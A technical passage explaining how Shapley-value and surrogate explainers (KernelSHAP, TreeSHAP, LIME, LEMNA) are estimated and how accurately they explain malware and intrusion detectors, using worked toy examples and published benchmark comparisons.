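Explaining one alert takes roughly 296,000 model calls, at 49 queries per order. Going from one feature to 48 only doubles the number of orders needed, because the number of features appears inside a logarithm. Halving the error would quadruple the number of orders.

The count assumes one model call per coalition, as under the baseline rule. The marginal rule averages over many replacement rows, and using 100 rows would require 100 times as many model calls. The tool can avoid this by drawing one row at random for each order. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, show that averaging over orders and random rows together gives the same Shapley values. Each contribution still lies between −1 and 1, so the bound is unchanged.

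Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it allows for the worst possible spread. For feature a in the toy file, we know the spread and can compare:

| What is known about feature a | Inequality | Orders for error 0.05 at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Scores lie between 0 and 1 | Hoeffding, r = 2 | 2,952 |
| Contributions lie between 0.2 and 0.7 | Hoeffding, r = 0.5 | 185 |
| Variance is 0.0625 | Chebyshev | 500 |

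An analyst rarely knows the range or variance in advance, and estimating them from a few orders is risky when a feature matters only in combination with others. Suppose an attacker adds c to the toy file, which lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.3. The Shapley value of c is −0.2, but c changes the score, by −0.6, only when it is added after both a and b. There is a 30% chance that three random orders all miss this effect. If an added feature works only in combination with nine others, it changes the score in one order out of ten, and even 20 random orders have a 12% chance of missing it. Small samples are especially prone to miss evasion edits that offset a combination of suspicious traits.

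### KernelSHAP as a weighted regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, obtains all the attributions from one regression. It looks for an additive function, v(∅) plus the sum of φ_i over the features in S, that comes as close as possible to v(S). Each coalition's squared error gets the weight

μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes these two as hard constraints. The fit must match both scores exactly, which enforces efficiency. If the regression includes all coalitions, its coefficients equal the Shapley values.

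The toy file has six coalitions besides the empty and the full one, and for d = 3 each has a weight of 1/3. The best fit is again 0.45, 0.35 and 0, which are the correct Shapley values, even though the fit misses the scores of four of the six coalitions by 0.25. It misses them because no additive function can represent the interaction between a and b.

In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probability proportional to μ, queries the detector on each, and solves the smaller regression. With 48 features, 23% of the sampled coalitions contain just one feature or all but one, and fewer than 1% contain exactly 24. The SHAP library also pairs each sampled coalition with its complement, and it includes every coalition of a given size if the query limit is high enough.

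Query budgets in published work can be small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) used KernelSHAP with 200 sampled coalitions per explanation for a neural network that detects phishing from 48 features. The 6,050 orders computed above aren't a requirement for KernelSHAP, because the Hoeffding bound applies to an estimator that averages independent contributions to each feature, while KernelSHAP fits all the values jointly. But 200 coalitions take only about as many queries as four random orders, for which the Hoeffding bound guarantees nothing useful, so any claim that 200 are enough has to be supported by results about KernelSHAP itself.

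### Guarantees for KernelSHAP and its successors

Covert and Lee could only prove that KernelSHAP is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the Shapley values as the number of samples grows. They could not determine whether it is unbiased, because the sampled coalitions appear in two interacting parts of the regression formula. They therefore built an unbiased version that computes one of these parts exactly.

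On four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same mean squared error. In repeated runs on census data, variance caused most of the error in both versions, and the original had almost no bias. Pairing each coalition with its complement made the original about nine times faster on average.

Covert and Lee also offer a stopping rule, which is probably more useful to a security team than a worst-case bound. The tool estimates the standard deviation of each attribution as it runs, and stops when the largest falls below, for instance, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. The results come with confidence intervals. For the original KernelSHAP, this relies on variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of samples, which they observed but did not prove. *Shapley Values* (2025) later showed that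 the sampled estimates approach a normal distribution as the number of samples grows, and that if the game is purely additive, the estimate is exact as soon as the sampled coalitions determine a unique fit.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how the coalitions are drawn. A leverage score measures how much one row of a regression can influence the fit. They proved that here it depends only on a coalition's size and is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions of that size. Sampling by leverage is therefore easy: draw a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, needs on the order of

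d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

queries to bring the regression's squared error within a factor 1 + ε of the best possible, with probability 1 − δ. The squared distance from the true attributions is then at most εγ times their own squared length. Here γ measures how poorly an additive function fits the game. It is 0 for a purely additive detector and about 1.1 for the toy file. Strong interactions thus weaken the guarantee, and in the experiments of Musco and Witter they also made the estimates worse.

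With ten queries per feature on a dataset about communities and crime, the median error was 30% of the length of the attribution vector for plain KernelSHAP, 13% for the SHAP library's optimised version and 10% for Leverage SHAP. The phishing study used about four queries per feature, while the smallest number tested here was five. None of the test datasets is a security dataset, so these percentages only suggest how large the error might be.

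*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gave the first guarantee for KernelSHAP itself that holds for a finite number of samples. It rewrote the constrained regression as an ordinary one, which made the interacting terms tractable. KernelSHAP needs at most about log d times as many samples as leverage sampling, and on some games it needs far fewer. No sampling scheme was best in all of the paper's experiments. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so a phishing team cannot use it to determine whether 200 samples suffice.

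A newer bound does contain its constants. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, study unbiased estimators that multiply each sampled score by a known vector and average the results. They bound the error of the whole attribution vector at once, so they do not need a union bound over features. For scores between 0 and 1 the number of queries is at most

(4dD/ε²) ln(2/δ)

where D is about 7.4 for 48 features. Here ε limits the square root of the summed squared errors, which is stricter than limiting each feature's error separately. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 2.1 million queries. Permutation sampling with the Hoeffding bound would need about 14 million for the same guarantee. The dependence on δ is also mild. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% doubles the number of queries, whereas a bound proportional to 1/δ, like the main term in Chen and colleagues' theorem, grows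 fiftyfold.

Li, Yu and Low also show that pairing reduces the mean squared error of their estimators if the product of the scores of a random coalition and its complement is positive on average. This condition always holds for a detector whose scores are positive probabilities, but it can fail if scores can be positive or negative.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles without sampling coalitions or orders. It requires access to the trees, so an outsider who can only query the detector cannot use it.

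Suppose removed features take their values from one background row. Any mixture of the file and that row ends in exactly one leaf of a tree. The tree's score is therefore a sum of small games, one per leaf, each worth the leaf's value when the mixture reaches it. On the path to a leaf, let A be the features for which only the file meets the conditions, and B those for which only the background row does. The mixture reaches the leaf when it keeps all of A and none of B. (If neither the file nor the row meets some condition, no mixture gets there.) In a random order, a feature in A opens the leaf if it arrives after the rest of A and before all of B. The probability of this is

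(|A| − 1)! |B|! / (|A| + |B|)!

and the feature's credit is this probability times the leaf's value. A feature in B closes the leaf if it arrives after all of A and before the rest of B, and it gets a negative credit in the same way.

Written as a tree that splits on a, then b, then c, the toy detector has four leaves that a mixture of the file and the zero baseline can reach:

| Leaf | Value | Credit to a | Credit to b |
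|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, no c | 0.9 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| a without b | 0.3 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| b without a | 0.2 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| neither | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Sum | | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Additivity lets the program sum these credits over all trees and average them over all background rows. The work grows with the number of leaves and rows rather than with 2^d. An ensemble of 200 trees with six levels of splits has at most 12,800 leaves.

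When the user supplies background data, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values under the marginal rule for those rows. Without background data, it follows both branches at each split on a removed feature and weights them by how many training examples took each branch. Covert and colleagues classify this as the distribution "taken from the trees themselves". *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) identifies it as the exception in the SHAP library, where most methods use the marginal rule. Supplying or omitting background data therefore changes which quantity TreeSHAP computes exactly.

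Attributions for different models can also be in different units. Rajhans and Khawarev point out that TreeSHAP gave attributions in log-odds for their XGBoost model (gradient-boosted trees) and in probabilities for their random forest. An attribution of +1 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98, so comparing the raw numbers from two such detectors is meaningless.

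Even a method that computes Shapley values exactly for a given set of background rows has sampling error from the choice of those rows. Laberge and colleagues report that explainers in the SHAP library, including the one for trees, pick 100 rows at random when the user supplies more. The attribution is an average over these rows of values between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. For 48 features, it guarantees an error below 0.39 with 100 rows, and guaranteeing an error below 0.05 takes 6,050 rows, the same number as before. Actual errors are usually much smaller, since attributions seldom vary that widely between rows.

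### An accurate answer to which question?

Every bound so far limits the error in estimating the exact Shapley value of a given game. Musco and Witter state that their analysis takes the value function v as fixed, and Chen and colleagues say that theirs works for any v. The choice of removal rule can change an attribution far more than sampling error does. In the toy file, a's exact attribution was 0.450 under the baseline rule and 0.185 under the conditional rule. This difference is more than five times the error of 0.05 that takes 296,000 queries to guarantee for 48 features.

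More queries also do not help an analyst learn which edits would reverse the verdict, since the two toy detectors would have identical attributions however many queries were used. A direct search would be a better use of the queries. With 48 features, there are 213,052 ways to remove between one and four of them. Each takes one query under the baseline rule, so 296,000 calls would be enough to test every such edit and find exactly which ones turn the alert benign. That search would ignore features an attacker might add, and some of the edits would break the file.

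### When somebody chooses the sample

The bounds also assume that the orders, coalitions and background rows are drawn at random and not selected afterward. Rerunning an explainer and keeping the most convenient result violates this assumption. If a bound fails at most 5% of the time for one run, the chance that it fails for at least one of 20 independent runs can be as high as 64%.

Choosing the background rows is far more effective. In the earlier Drebin example, where 30% of apps request the text-message permission, the permission's attribution under the marginal rule is 0.84. If 90% of the background apps request it, the attribution falls to 0.12 for the same detector and file. A careful cheater would pick apps that have this permission but lack other suspicious features, so their scores still look typical.

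Laberge and colleagues automate the selection of misleading background records for a fairness audit. A company wants to hide that its model relies on a sensitive feature such as gender. The auditor can query the model and knows the model's scores for the whole dataset, but for privacy reasons receives only a sample of complete records. The company first computes how much each possible background record contributes to the sensitive feature's attribution. It then gives the records unequal sampling weights that push the attribution towards zero, with a penalty for moving the distribution of scores away from the original. The auditor runs the standard SHAP software on the supplied records and reproduces the misleading result.

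Across 46 attacks with samples of 200 records, the sensitive feature's attribution shrank by a median of about 90% on the criminal reoffending and bank marketing datasets. The median was about 50% on the census income and community crime datasets, though the best attack on each reached 90%. These attributions explain differences between groups, but a single file's attribution is also an average over background rows, so the same reweighting would work on it too.

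The proposed detection test compares the model's scores on the supplied records with its scores on the full data, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for differences in the whole distribution and a Wald test for a difference in the mean. On honest samples the combined test raised a false alarm 3.8% to 5.0% of the time, as intended for a 5% significance level. It consistently failed to detect the manipulated samples, partly because the company runs the same test in advance and keeps only weights that rarely trigger it. The test also compares only scores, and many different records share the same score. The test systematically caught an earlier attack that altered the records themselves.

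Like deceptive detectors, this attack suits a vendor or an insider better than a malware author who only submits files, because an outsider would have to get enough files into the collection from which a security team draws its background rows. Unlike the auditor, a security team often has plenty of its own traffic or files, so it can draw a fresh background at random from data it trusts and check whether the attributions change.

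## How LIME fits a local surrogate

LIME, which appeared a year before KernelSHAP, also fits an additive function to the detector's scores on reduced versions of the input, but it isn't derived from axioms about fair division. It assumes that even a complicated detector is roughly linear close to any one input. LIME therefore fits a linear model, called the local surrogate, to approximate the detector near that input, and uses the model's coefficients as the explanation.

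### From one file to a list of coefficients

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that works for any classifier with a score:

1. Describe the input x by a binary vector x′ of features that a person can read. For a text these are the words it contains, even if the classifier uses something less readable. For an Android app they could be its Drebin strings.
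2. Keep a random number of these features, chosen at random, and remove the rest. Each selection z′ corresponds to a reduced version z of the input. Query the detector for its score f(z).
3. Give each version a weight that falls with its distance D from the input, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ is the kernel width.
4. Fit a linear model g with few non-zero coefficients to the weighted scores.

The fit minimises

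Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the samples and Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ω is infinite if g uses more than K words. Finding the best K words directly is intractable, so LIME selects K of them with the Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares. In 2016, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop.

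The result is a linear model with a small weighted error on the samples LIME drew. LIME has no efficiency axiom, so its coefficients need not add up to the classifier's score, and the surrogate's score can differ from the classifier's even on the input being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear near the input. They tested LIME on simple product-review classifiers, each of which used at most ten words from any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

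### The kernel width on the toy detector

The four versions of the toy file score 0.9 with traits a and b, 0.3 with a alone, 0.2 with b alone and 0.1 with neither. Since no linear function matches all four scores, the weights determine where the surrogate is wrong.

Suppose LIME samples the four versions equally often. If they all have the same weight, the best fit has coefficients of 0.45 for a and 0.35 for b, and it gives the file a score of 0.775 instead of 0.9. If the kernel is so narrow that the version with neither trait has practically no weight compared with the others, a linear function can match the three remaining scores exactly, with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.6. This surrogate gives the file the correct score of 0.9, but it predicts −0.4 for a file with neither trait.

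For widths in between, if D² is the number of removed features, each removal multiplies the weight by q = exp(−1/σ²). The coefficients are then 0.2 + 0.5/(1 + q) for a and 0.1 + 0.5/(1 + q) for b.

| Kernel width σ | a | b | Surrogate's score for the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.864 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.900 |
| close to zero | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.900 |

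The detector is the same in every row, but the kernel width changes how LIME assigns the 0.5 that a and b add only in combination. With equal weights, LIME assigns half of it to each trait. With the narrowest kernel, it assigns the full 0.5 to each, so the coefficients sum to 1.3, more than the whole score. For a detector without interactions, such as Drebin's plain sum, LIME would recover the detector's own weights at any width.

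The narrow kernel's weight of 0.6 for b is exactly how much the score drops if an attacker deletes b and keeps everything else. The wide kernel's 0.35 is the average drop from deleting b, taken over versions with and without a. Both weights are accurate, but an analyst who sees only "b: 0.6" or "b: 0.35" can't tell which of these drops it measures.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well the surrogate fits. This helps users spot a poor surrogate, but it doesn't show which width to use. On the toy file, the share of variance explained (R²) is 0.84 with equal weights and 1 in the narrow limit, because three points are easier to fit than four. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a related problem from a controlled comparison of ways to divide a numerical feature into ranges. LIME's R² stayed essentially constant across conditions in which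 its attributions changed.

A kernel can also be too narrow to be useful, because LIME's software normally adds a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero. With 5,000 samples and the default penalty of 1, this hardly matters at ordinary widths. But at σ = 0.3, the reduced versions of the toy file get so little weight that both coefficients drop to about 0.01, making the surrogate almost constant.

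### Numerical features and the default settings

For numeric features, such as the duration of a network flow, LIME's software divides each feature's range into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data. To create a sample, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each value lies in the same bin as the original. An explanation therefore refers to "duration between 10 and 15 seconds" rather than just "duration".

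The average sample differs from the input in three quarters of its features, which is hardly a close neighbour, yet by default it keeps more than half of the full weight. (The default width for d features is ¾√d according to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) and √(0.75d) according to Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The statement holds for both.) Garreau and von Luxburg show that with a large width and many samples, the coefficient of a feature approaches

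4/3 × (average score when the feature is in the input's bin − average score overall)

with both averages taken over LIME's own samples. They consider the default width satisfactory because it avoids the erratic behaviour of narrow kernels. The price is that the explanation describes typical behaviour across the whole training range, and an unusual combination of traits near one suspicious flow contributes little to such averages.

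### What LIME recovers from a linear model

If a method can't explain a linear model, there is little reason to trust it on a neural network. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, ran this check on a simplified LIME, which assumes normally distributed data and weights samples by their actual distance from the input. If the detector has slope a_j in feature j, the coefficient settles, as the number of samples grows, at

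β_j = −a_j θ_j / [ α_j (1 − α_j) ]

Here α_j is the weighted share of samples in the input's bin, and θ_j is proportional to the difference in weighted density between the bin's upper and lower edges. The coefficient is therefore proportional to the slope, and a feature the detector ignores has a coefficient of zero.

The other factors can distort the coefficients. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further unused features, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero. This happens when the weighted distribution is centred on the input's bin, which makes θ_j zero. Samples inside the bin then have the same average x₂ as samples outside it, so the regression gives x₂ no effect.

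With LIME's default weights, the width can't cause this cancellation in a linear model. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* derives a simpler formula for that case, which doesn't contain the width at all:

β_j = a_j × (mean of the input's bin − average of the other bins' means)

The number of bins can still reduce a feature's coefficient to zero, even when the detector relies on that feature. For example, suppose a detector uses only connection duration, its score rises by 0.04 per second, and durations are spread evenly from 0 to 20 seconds. If LIME explains an 11-second connection using four bins, the connection's bin has a mean of 12.5 seconds and the other bins average 9.17, so the coefficient is 0.13. With five bins, both averages are 10 seconds, so the coefficient is zero.

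With four bins, a connection of 10.1 seconds gets +0.13 and one of 9.9 seconds gets −0.13, because they fall in different bins. But two flows that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the detector flags only one of them. An attacker who stays inside the bins can therefore cross the detector's threshold without changing the explanation.

For non-linear models the width matters again, and changing it can reverse a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this for a model of wine quality data, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found a word whose coefficient was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default for text is 25, so a user who keeps the default would not see that reversal. But someone who wants a particular sign could search for a width that produces it, and there is no agreed rule for showing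 that the width is wrong. *Regional Explanations* (2026) explains that this is because choosing the best width would require knowing each feature's true local importance, which is what the user hoped to learn.

### The same regression as KernelSHAP, with different weights

Lundberg and Lee describe KernelSHAP as linear LIME plus Shapley values. They kept LIME's weighted regression, dropped the penalty and replaced the distance-based weights. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are removed, whereas the Shapley weights rise again when few features remain. Attributions computed with LIME's weights generally violate efficiency, consistency or both.

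On the toy file with two traits, equal weights gave the Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.35, but this is a coincidence of having only two features. Suppose the attacker adds c, which lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3. There are now eight versions of the file, and the weights lead to quite different explanations:

| Weights | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (LIME, very wide kernel) | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
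| Shapley (KernelSHAP) | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

Only the Shapley row satisfies efficiency. But an analyst who wants to know what the attacker did would learn most from the last row, where c has the largest coefficient in magnitude and that coefficient equals the effect of removing c. The wide kernel ranks c last of the three features.

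An attacker can easily defeat this advantage of a narrow kernel by adding two features, each of which cancels the suspicious combination on its own. Removing only one of them leaves the score at 0.3, so a surrogate fitted with the narrow kernel gives both a coefficient of zero.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also found that replacing LIME's exponential kernel with the Shapley kernel significantly changes how non-linear effects are shared among features, so the choice of kernel matters for a detector whose features interact strongly.

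### Why two runs disagree

LIME's coefficients vary between runs even when the detector always returns the same score for the same input. LIME draws new random samples in every run, and if no linear function matches every score, the best fit depends on which samples were drawn. KernelSHAP's estimates vary for the same reason. For numerical features, the random values within each bin add further variation.

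The variation shrinks as the number of samples grows. Garreau and von Luxburg prove this with an explicit bound, but its constants are too large to help choose a sample size. For ten features, four bins, the default width and scores between 0 and 1, the bound requires about 6 × 10²⁰ samples to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. In their experiments on linear models with 10 and 20 features, 5,000 samples were enough for the average coefficients to match the theory.

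Security detectors often have far more features. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) explained the same inputs three times with 500 samples per run and measured how many of the top features two runs shared. For LIME, the average was 48% on an Android detector with Drebin's features and 45% on a detector of malicious PDFs with 135 features. It was 4% on a second Android detector, which reads an app's raw instructions. Some of those apps have more than 500,000 features, and 500 scores can't determine that many coefficients without a penalty. KernelSHAP was no more stable on any of the detectors.

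Fixing the random seed would make the runs agree, but only by hiding the uncertainty. Covert and Lee suggest that their work on detecting convergence and estimating uncertainty for KernelSHAP might carry over to LIME. Until a tool reports such estimates, running LIME several times is an easy way to check for uncertainty.

### LEMNA: a surrogate built for security

*LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) objects to two assumptions behind LIME. The first is that the detector is linear near the input. If the linear region is tiny, many of LIME's samples fall outside it and distort the fit. The second is that features act independently. But the meaning of a byte of machine code depends on the bytes around it, and a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step, can learn such dependencies.

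LEMNA (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation) addresses the first objection by fitting a mixture of K linear models. The fitting algorithm starts from a guess, then repeatedly assigns each sample to the linear models according to how well they match its score and refits each model to its samples. LEMNA then selects the model that best approximates the detector near the input and reports that model's largest coefficients.

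For the second objection, LEMNA uses the fused lasso, which limits how much neighbouring coefficients can differ:

Σ | β_j − β_(j−1) | ≤ S

A small S makes neighbouring features share similar coefficients, so the explanation highlights a run of bytes rather than an isolated one. Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001 for a network that finds where functions begin in machine code. They set it to 10,000 for their PDF malware detector, whose features depend less on one another.

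With a limit that loose, the fused lasso has almost no effect, so on malware LEMNA reduces to the mixture. The constraint would not suit most malware features anyway, because it links features adjacent in the vector, while a permission and the API call that needs it may be thousands of positions apart. Like LIME, LEMNA also creates its samples by removing features at random, so its queries still break the dependencies between features.

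The mixture has its own weakness, which the original toy file shows. Two linear models can match its four scores exactly if one passes through three of them and the other through the fourth. There are three ways to do this in which the first model includes the file's own score:

| Version left to the second model | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| neither trait | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| a alone | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| b alone | 0.2 | 0.6 |

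All three mixtures fit perfectly, but they give very different explanations, and the initial guess may decide which one the analyst gets. So the low fitting error that Guo and colleagues report for LEMNA doesn't show that its coefficients are right. Real cases leave even more freedom, because with six linear models and 135 features, LEMNA estimates 822 parameters from 500 samples. When Warnecke and colleagues repeated their runs, LEMNA's top features overlapped less between runs than LIME's on all four detectors they tested. On the PDF detector, the overlap was 30% for LEMNA and 45% for LIME.

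LEMNA is also slower than LIME. Guo and colleagues needed about ten seconds per explanation. Warnecke and colleagues measured run times roughly 90 to 930 times those of LIME, and the largest Android app took about an hour. In one malicious app, LEMNA marked 2,048 instructions as relevant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network's layers, marked 14. A small S encourages such long lists because it spreads relevance over neighbouring features.

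## How well the explanations describe detectors before any attack

LIME and SHAP explanations contain errors and random variation even when nobody tampers with the input. Measuring an attack's effect on the explanations requires knowing how large the errors and variation are without the attack.

Warnecke and colleagues set the pattern for measuring it. They rebuilt four published security systems, all of them neural networks:

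- **Drebin+** detects Android malware from Drebin's features.
- **Mimicus+** detects malicious PDFs from features such as the number of fonts.
- **DAMD** detects Android malware from an app's raw instructions.
- **VulDeePecker** looks for security flaws in snippets of C and C++ source code.

They tested three methods that only query the detector (LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP) and three that use the network's internals (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP). Their six criteria were accuracy, sparsity (how few features get a large attribution), completeness, stability, speed and robustness to attack. They judged robustness from published attacks rather than running their own.

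### Deleting the top features

Warnecke and colleagues measure accuracy with a deletion test. They set the k highest-ranked features to zero, query the detector again, and record its score for the class it originally predicted. They call this the descriptive accuracy:

DA_k(x) = f(x with its top k features set to 0)

If the verdict depends on the top-ranked features, the score falls quickly as k grows. The area under the curve of score against k summarises this, and smaller is better. In the toy file with traits a and b, the zero-baseline Shapley values rank a first, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. With b first, it would fall to 0.3 and then to 0.1, giving a slightly larger area.

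| System | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradients | LIME | LEMNA | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

Integrated Gradients does best on three systems and nearly ties with LIME on the fourth. KernelSHAP does worst on three of the four. On Drebin+, deleting the features it ranks highest barely affects the score. The Shapley axioms guarantee little here because they apply to exact values, and KernelSHAP had to estimate thousands of attributions from a sample. On DAMD, only Integrated Gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal substantially changed the score.

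### Explanations that are all zero

For one harmless app, KernelSHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero, while plain gradients highlighted the touchscreen feature, the launcher category and the internet permission. Removing features from a harmless app seldom makes it look malicious, so the versions that KernelSHAP samples all score about the same and its regression has little variation to fit.

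Warnecke and colleagues treat an explanation as incomplete if fewer than 5% of the reduced versions of an input get the opposite verdict. By this measure, the query-based methods fail on 66% of the apps in Drebin+, 45% in DAMD, 14% of the PDFs and 7% of the code snippets. Most failures are on harmless inputs. On Drebin+, the methods pass on 97% of malicious apps. For harmless apps, the paper gives a pass rate of 31% in one place and 24% in another, and only 31% is consistent with the overall failure rate of 66%.

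An all-zero explanation can be correct. With a zero baseline, exact Shapley values depend only on the scores of the app and its reduced versions. If all the reduced versions, down to the empty app, score the same as the app itself, every exact value is zero, and more queries won't change that. A different removal rule might give nonzero values. Under the marginal rule, the absence of feature c received a nonzero value in the toy file, and the absence of suspicious permissions could similarly receive one in a harmless app.

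Evasion also produces a benign verdict, but the explanation is not necessarily empty. In the earlier Drebin example, an attacker adds three components to an app with three suspicious features, which lowers its score to 0.6. If an explainer keeps each of these six features with probability one half, 22% of the reduced versions exceed the threshold of 1.0. This is far above the 5% cutoff, so the explainer has enough variation to fit.

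### Repeated runs and run time

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP return the same result on every run. KernelSHAP's top features overlapped between runs by 26% on Drebin+, 41% on Mimicus+, 44% on VulDeePecker and less than 1% on DAMD. LIME's top ten features overlapped by 48% on Drebin+, so about half of them changed between runs on the same app. Sampling noise alone could therefore explain a change in half of LIME's list after an attacker edits the app.

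LIME took about 0.03 seconds per input on three of the systems and 0.7 seconds on DAMD. KernelSHAP took between 0.4 and 9 seconds, and LRP took at most 0.03 seconds. These times exclude creating the perturbed inputs and running the detector on them, so the query-based methods are slower in practice.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or LRP for people with access to the network, and LIME for people without it. They also suggest that people without access train a copy of the detector on its predictions and explain the copy. LRP explanations of the copies shared about seven of the top ten features with explanations of the originals on Drebin+, and five or six on Mimicus+. Neither Integrated Gradients nor LRP works directly on tree ensembles.

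### LIME, SHAP and LEMNA on Android malware

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) independently ran a similar comparison in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, testing LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that produce if-then rules, Anchor and LORE. Their main detectors were random forests with 295 features, trained on five collections of Android malware. Some separated malware from harmless apps, and others sorted malware into families.

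The five methods gave very different explanations. The average similarity between their top features was below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one malicious app, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence of malice, while SHAP counted it as evidence against it.

| | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability across similar detectors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 | below 0.4 |
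| Similarity within a malware family | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Similarity between families | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Robustness (the difference) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Seconds per explanation | 0.5–1.6 | 0.1–4.5 | 2.1–2.6 |

Fan and colleagues measured stability by training forests of 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and comparing their explanations of the same app. LIME's score of 0.85 therefore reflects both sampling noise and small differences between detectors, yet it is well above the 48% that Warnecke and colleagues measured for repeated runs on Drebin+. One likely reason is that Fan and colleagues used fewer features, and 295 coefficients are much easier to estimate than thousands.

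Their robustness score, which also involves no attacker, is higher when a method gives similar explanations for members of one malware family and different ones for other families. The table shows averages over 36 families, and SHAP's score ranged from 0.10 to 0.88 across individual families. A low score does not necessarily mean that the explanations are unfaithful, because a faithful method should explain two members of a family differently if the detector recognises them by different traits.

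The third measure, effectiveness, comes closest to descriptive accuracy. Fan and colleagues flip the values of each explanation's top features between 0 and 1 and check whether the verdict changes. LIME did best. Flipping enough of its top features changed nearly all verdicts, and on one dataset flipping five changed the verdict for 71% of the apps. For malware detection, SHAP ranked below LIME and the rule-based LORE, and LEMNA ranked last. The rankings were much the same for three other types of detector, including a neural network.

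The flipping test may understate SHAP's accuracy. In the example app, three of SHAP's top five features have negative weights, so they count against the malicious verdict. Flipping them should make the app look more malicious, so a method that ranks features by absolute weight can do badly on this test even if its attributions are accurate.

### Intrusion detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of network intrusion rank the methods differently. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, used a recurrent network to sort real alerts from the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology into important and irrelevant ones. They tested each explanation by replacing random sets of features with baseline values and correlating the fall in score with the sum of the replaced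 features' attributions. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, replaced top-ranked features with their means and also computed a correlation. The last column shows their averages for neural networks on four public datasets.

| Method | Warnecke and colleagues (area, lower is better) | Kalakoti and colleagues (correlation, higher is better) | El-Mahmoud and colleagues (correlation, higher is better) |
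|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| DeepLIFT | not tested | 0.76 | 0.51 |

(DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a reference input.)

Integrated Gradients is the best of these methods in the first column and the worst in the second, while SHAP is the worst in the first and the best in the third. The studies used different detectors and tests, and some used different versions of SHAP. Warnecke and colleagues used KernelSHAP, while Kalakoti and colleagues used DeepExplainer, which reads the neural network's internals. A team choosing a method has to test the candidates on its own detector.

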